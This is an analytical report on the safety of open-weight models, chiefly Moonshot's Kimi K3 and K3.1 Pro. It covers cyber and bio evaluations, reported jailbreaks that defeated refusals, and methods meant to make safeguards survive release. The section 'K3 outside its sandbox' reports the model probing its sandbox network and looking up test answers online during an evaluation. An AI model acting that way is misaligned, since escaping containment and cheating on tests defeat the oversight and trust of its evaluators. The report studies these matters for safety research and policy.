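The assessment covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which cyber tests the institutes could run. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The institutes also tested K3 as Moonshot had trained it, but an attacker with the weights can train it further.

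The results also went out of date quickly. Moonshot launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. The new model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its gains to much more training after the main run, mostly reinforcement learning. A government that had judged K3 harmless enough in July would have had to assess the new model three months later.

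### Refusals and biological weapons

Kimi models look quite safe when people ask them directly for something harmful. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of another open model, tested K3 on a large set of chat-safety tasks. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 on safety over several turns of conversation, and refused 96% of the requests in a set written for the United Arab Emirates.

These scores are little help in predicting how Kimi would respond to a determined attacker. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used a simple, reusable trick.

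K3 had a similar weakness. In July the security firm Mindgard got K2.6 and K3 Swarm to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, BBC). Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The refusals failed, but the episode doesn't show that the instructions would have worked, which is what matters for judging how dangerous the model is.

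To judge open weights, testers need to measure a model's knowledge separately from its refusals. The developer of Beam ran biology benchmarks on twelve open models, including K3. For one benchmark, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives accuracy over all answers and over only the answers that weren't refusals. The second figure is better for this purpose because a refusal can hide knowledge that an attacker could get at. One weakness of the method is that three open models, one of them an earlier Kimi, graded the answers, so an error about virology shared by all three would go unnoticed.

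### K3 outside its sandbox

Amodei also wanted tests for alignment. The best-known alignment result for K3 came from an accident in a cyber test. In early August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet. K3 had probed the network settings, found that it could reach some websites, and looked up the test answers on public sites such as GitHub, but it hadn't attacked anyone.

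The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) misleadingly called this an escape from a British government testing environment. Frontier Security ran the test itself in the default sandbox of Inspect, a free tool that AISI publishes. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), AISI called the firm's criticism of the sandbox inaccurate and irresponsible and pointed out that users have to configure Inspect for their own needs.

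Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacks guardrails that other advanced models usually have. The evidence for this is weak, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left their test environments too, and OpenAI's went on to attack Hugging Face. K3 may have behaved better only because the answers were easy to find. A fair comparison would run all of these models many times in the same insecure sandbox and record how often each one leaves and what it does next.

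### Why safeguards don't survive release

A closed developer has three main layers of protection: it trains the model to refuse, runs separate classifiers on requests and answers, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. Only the model's trained refusals are part of the weights.

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline certain requests, but it doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to decline less often. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training, since the model doesn't have to learn anything new. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. Even without retraining, the refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely slowed AISI's testers.

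Hosting companies can leave out the classifiers, just as private users can. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the official weights on another company's servers, where there was none. (He also turned off the model's reasoning in the second case, so any difference between the two can't be put down to the filter alone.)

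Monitoring also fails, because a downloaded model is a file of numbers that other software reads, with no means of reporting its use to the developer. If the developer supplied software that did report back, users could run the weights with different software.

So a safeguard that lasts has to change what the model can do, and the developer has to build it in before release.

### Filtering the training data

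A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

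The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in published weights, but the attack used fairly little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual 6 × N × D estimate, which is roughly nine hours on a single H100. A well-funded attacker could use far more. Collecting that much relevant text may be harder than getting the compute, and a group that could do it would probably need the model less.

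A bigger limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. K3 can read very long documents and search the web, so an attacker could supply some of the papers that filtering removes. This matters less for hands-on knowledge that nobody writes down, but a model wouldn't have learned that from its training data anyway. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers, who have to get it from another model.

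### Moonshot's attempt with K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

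The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take full control. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

The effect was small and may not be real. All four published scores, including K3's 33.3%, are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the model's score fell by only two tasks after the cuts, from 19 to 17, which could easily be luck.

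The result is weaker evidence about *Deep Ignorance* than it seems. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already been through its main training run, and removed data only from the later stages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. But Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking is harder to filter out than virology. A programmer who can find a memory error and explain why it is dangerous has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and a coding model would be worse without that skill, while very few customers need their model to know how to enhance a virus.

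Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do. It may have had official encouragement as well as its own reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

### Modular training

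Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The research Amodei cites in his post is meant to avoid this drawback. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which puts each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own removable part of the model. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a software and research company, and two work at Anthropic.

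A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that holds much of what the model knows. GRAM adds a few small extra blocks, called modules, beside it. With four modules, the output of the layer is

output = core + m₁ × virology + m₂ × cybersecurity + m₃ × nuclear physics + m₄ × specialised code

where each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Training then works like this:

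1. The researchers label the training text as general or as belonging to one of the four fields.
2. When the model reads general text, it updates its core in the usual way. Sometimes a random module is switched on too, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model reads virology text, it uses the core and the virology module to predict the next word. It always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time.
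4. Virology knowledge therefore builds up mostly in the virology module.
5. After training, the developer can delete the module and publish the rest.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method when it describes the core as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment, the core also learned from about half of the virology batches. Freezing the core more often isolates the knowledge better but makes the model worse at virology when the module is on.

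The researchers measured success with a compute ratio, which compares a GRAM model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.60. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for everything it keeps and as low as possible for what it removes.

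They first tried the method on a tiny model of 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, using story topics in place of dangerous subjects. They then trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four fields.

| Compute ratio | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: general text | 0.94 | 0.96 |
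| Stories: topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Stories: one of the topics removed | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Realistic text: fields removed, half the labels missing | 0.60 | 0.85 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering when every document had a label, and much better when half the labels were missing. The second case is more realistic, because nobody can correctly label trillions of tokens. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. GRAM's virology module is already good at virology, so it seems to absorb most of what those papers teach.

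Training with GRAM took no more computing power than an ordinary run, with at most 10% more active parameters in the affected blocks, and general ability stayed close to normal. Filtering would need five training runs to produce five versions of the model. But an open-weight developer who publishes a single version needs only one filtered run, so GRAM wouldn't save that developer any training runs. GRAM makes more sense for a lab that wants to publish a trimmed model and sell the complete one to vetted customers, such as vaccine researchers.

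### How far the modular results reach

Roland and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a method that tries to erase knowledge after training mostly failed to resist. However, the attacker trained on only about 500,000 tokens, a six-hundredth of the largest amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data, even from filtered models.

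Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, which is encouraging. But they point out that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the abilities they were supposed to lack. A large model with its module removed could therefore give an attacker more help than a small one that has it.

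By the 6 × N × D rule, the researchers' largest model took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly 1/3,000 of the low estimate for K3. It also lacked K3's hundreds of experts. The researchers don't know whether the separation persists after the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and K3.1 Pro shows how much ability that stage can add. They measured how well the models predict text about virology, not whether the models could help anyone in a laboratory.

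Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. If the dangerous ability comes from general biology combined with good reasoning, deleting a module that holds virology papers won't remove it. Neither method addresses misalignment, because leaving out documents wouldn't stop a model from cheating on a test.

Amodei fairly calls the research promising, but it doesn't yet give open-weight developers a way to pass a strict safety test. Roland and colleagues mention open weights in only one sentence, where they say the method may be relevant to them. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it isn't sure it ever will.

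### Estimating the worst case before release

Since attackers can modify open weights, a developer should test the most dangerous version someone could make from them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one version of the model to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. It trained another on hacking competitions, and released neither version.

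OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. The company's safety advisers concluded that OpenAI had not reached that level even with its own advanced training tools. The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold.

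OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most of its tests, some other open model already scored about as well. Both answers contributed to its decision to publish.

This is a much better test than asking a model harmful questions and counting the refusals. It is also conservative in one respect, because few attackers can train models as well as OpenAI can. But it only shows what one team achieved in the time it had, and other people will keep finding better ways to train the same weights for as long as copies exist. OpenAI also judged its own product against its own threshold.

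The comparison with existing open models also lets small increases in danger compound. If every developer may release a model 5% more dangerous than the last one, ten releases raise the danger by 63% without anyone breaking the rule.

Moonshot applied a looser rule to K3.1 Pro. It aimed not to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and argued that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But developers run those closed models behind safeguards and monitor their use, so attackers don't have the same access to them. The fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's open model, which scored slightly higher on Moonshot's test.

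Moonshot's figures also allow a rough worst-case estimate. An attacker could train the released model on the kind of security data that Moonshot removed, so the version trained with that data, which scored 90.5%, is a better guide to the risk than the released version, which scored 81%. A thorough attacker might get an even higher score.

There is still no standard way to do such tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists three main methods: automated tests, attacks by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. It says the field's methods are immature, partly because evaluators often don't explain how they ran their tests.

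The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights is also short. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and planned to wait at most twelve days for K3.1 Pro. Until the weights were published, outsiders could query the models on Moonshot's service, but only Moonshot could train modified versions. The K3.1 Pro files were available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page by 4 November, and Struppek and colleagues published their bypass five days later.
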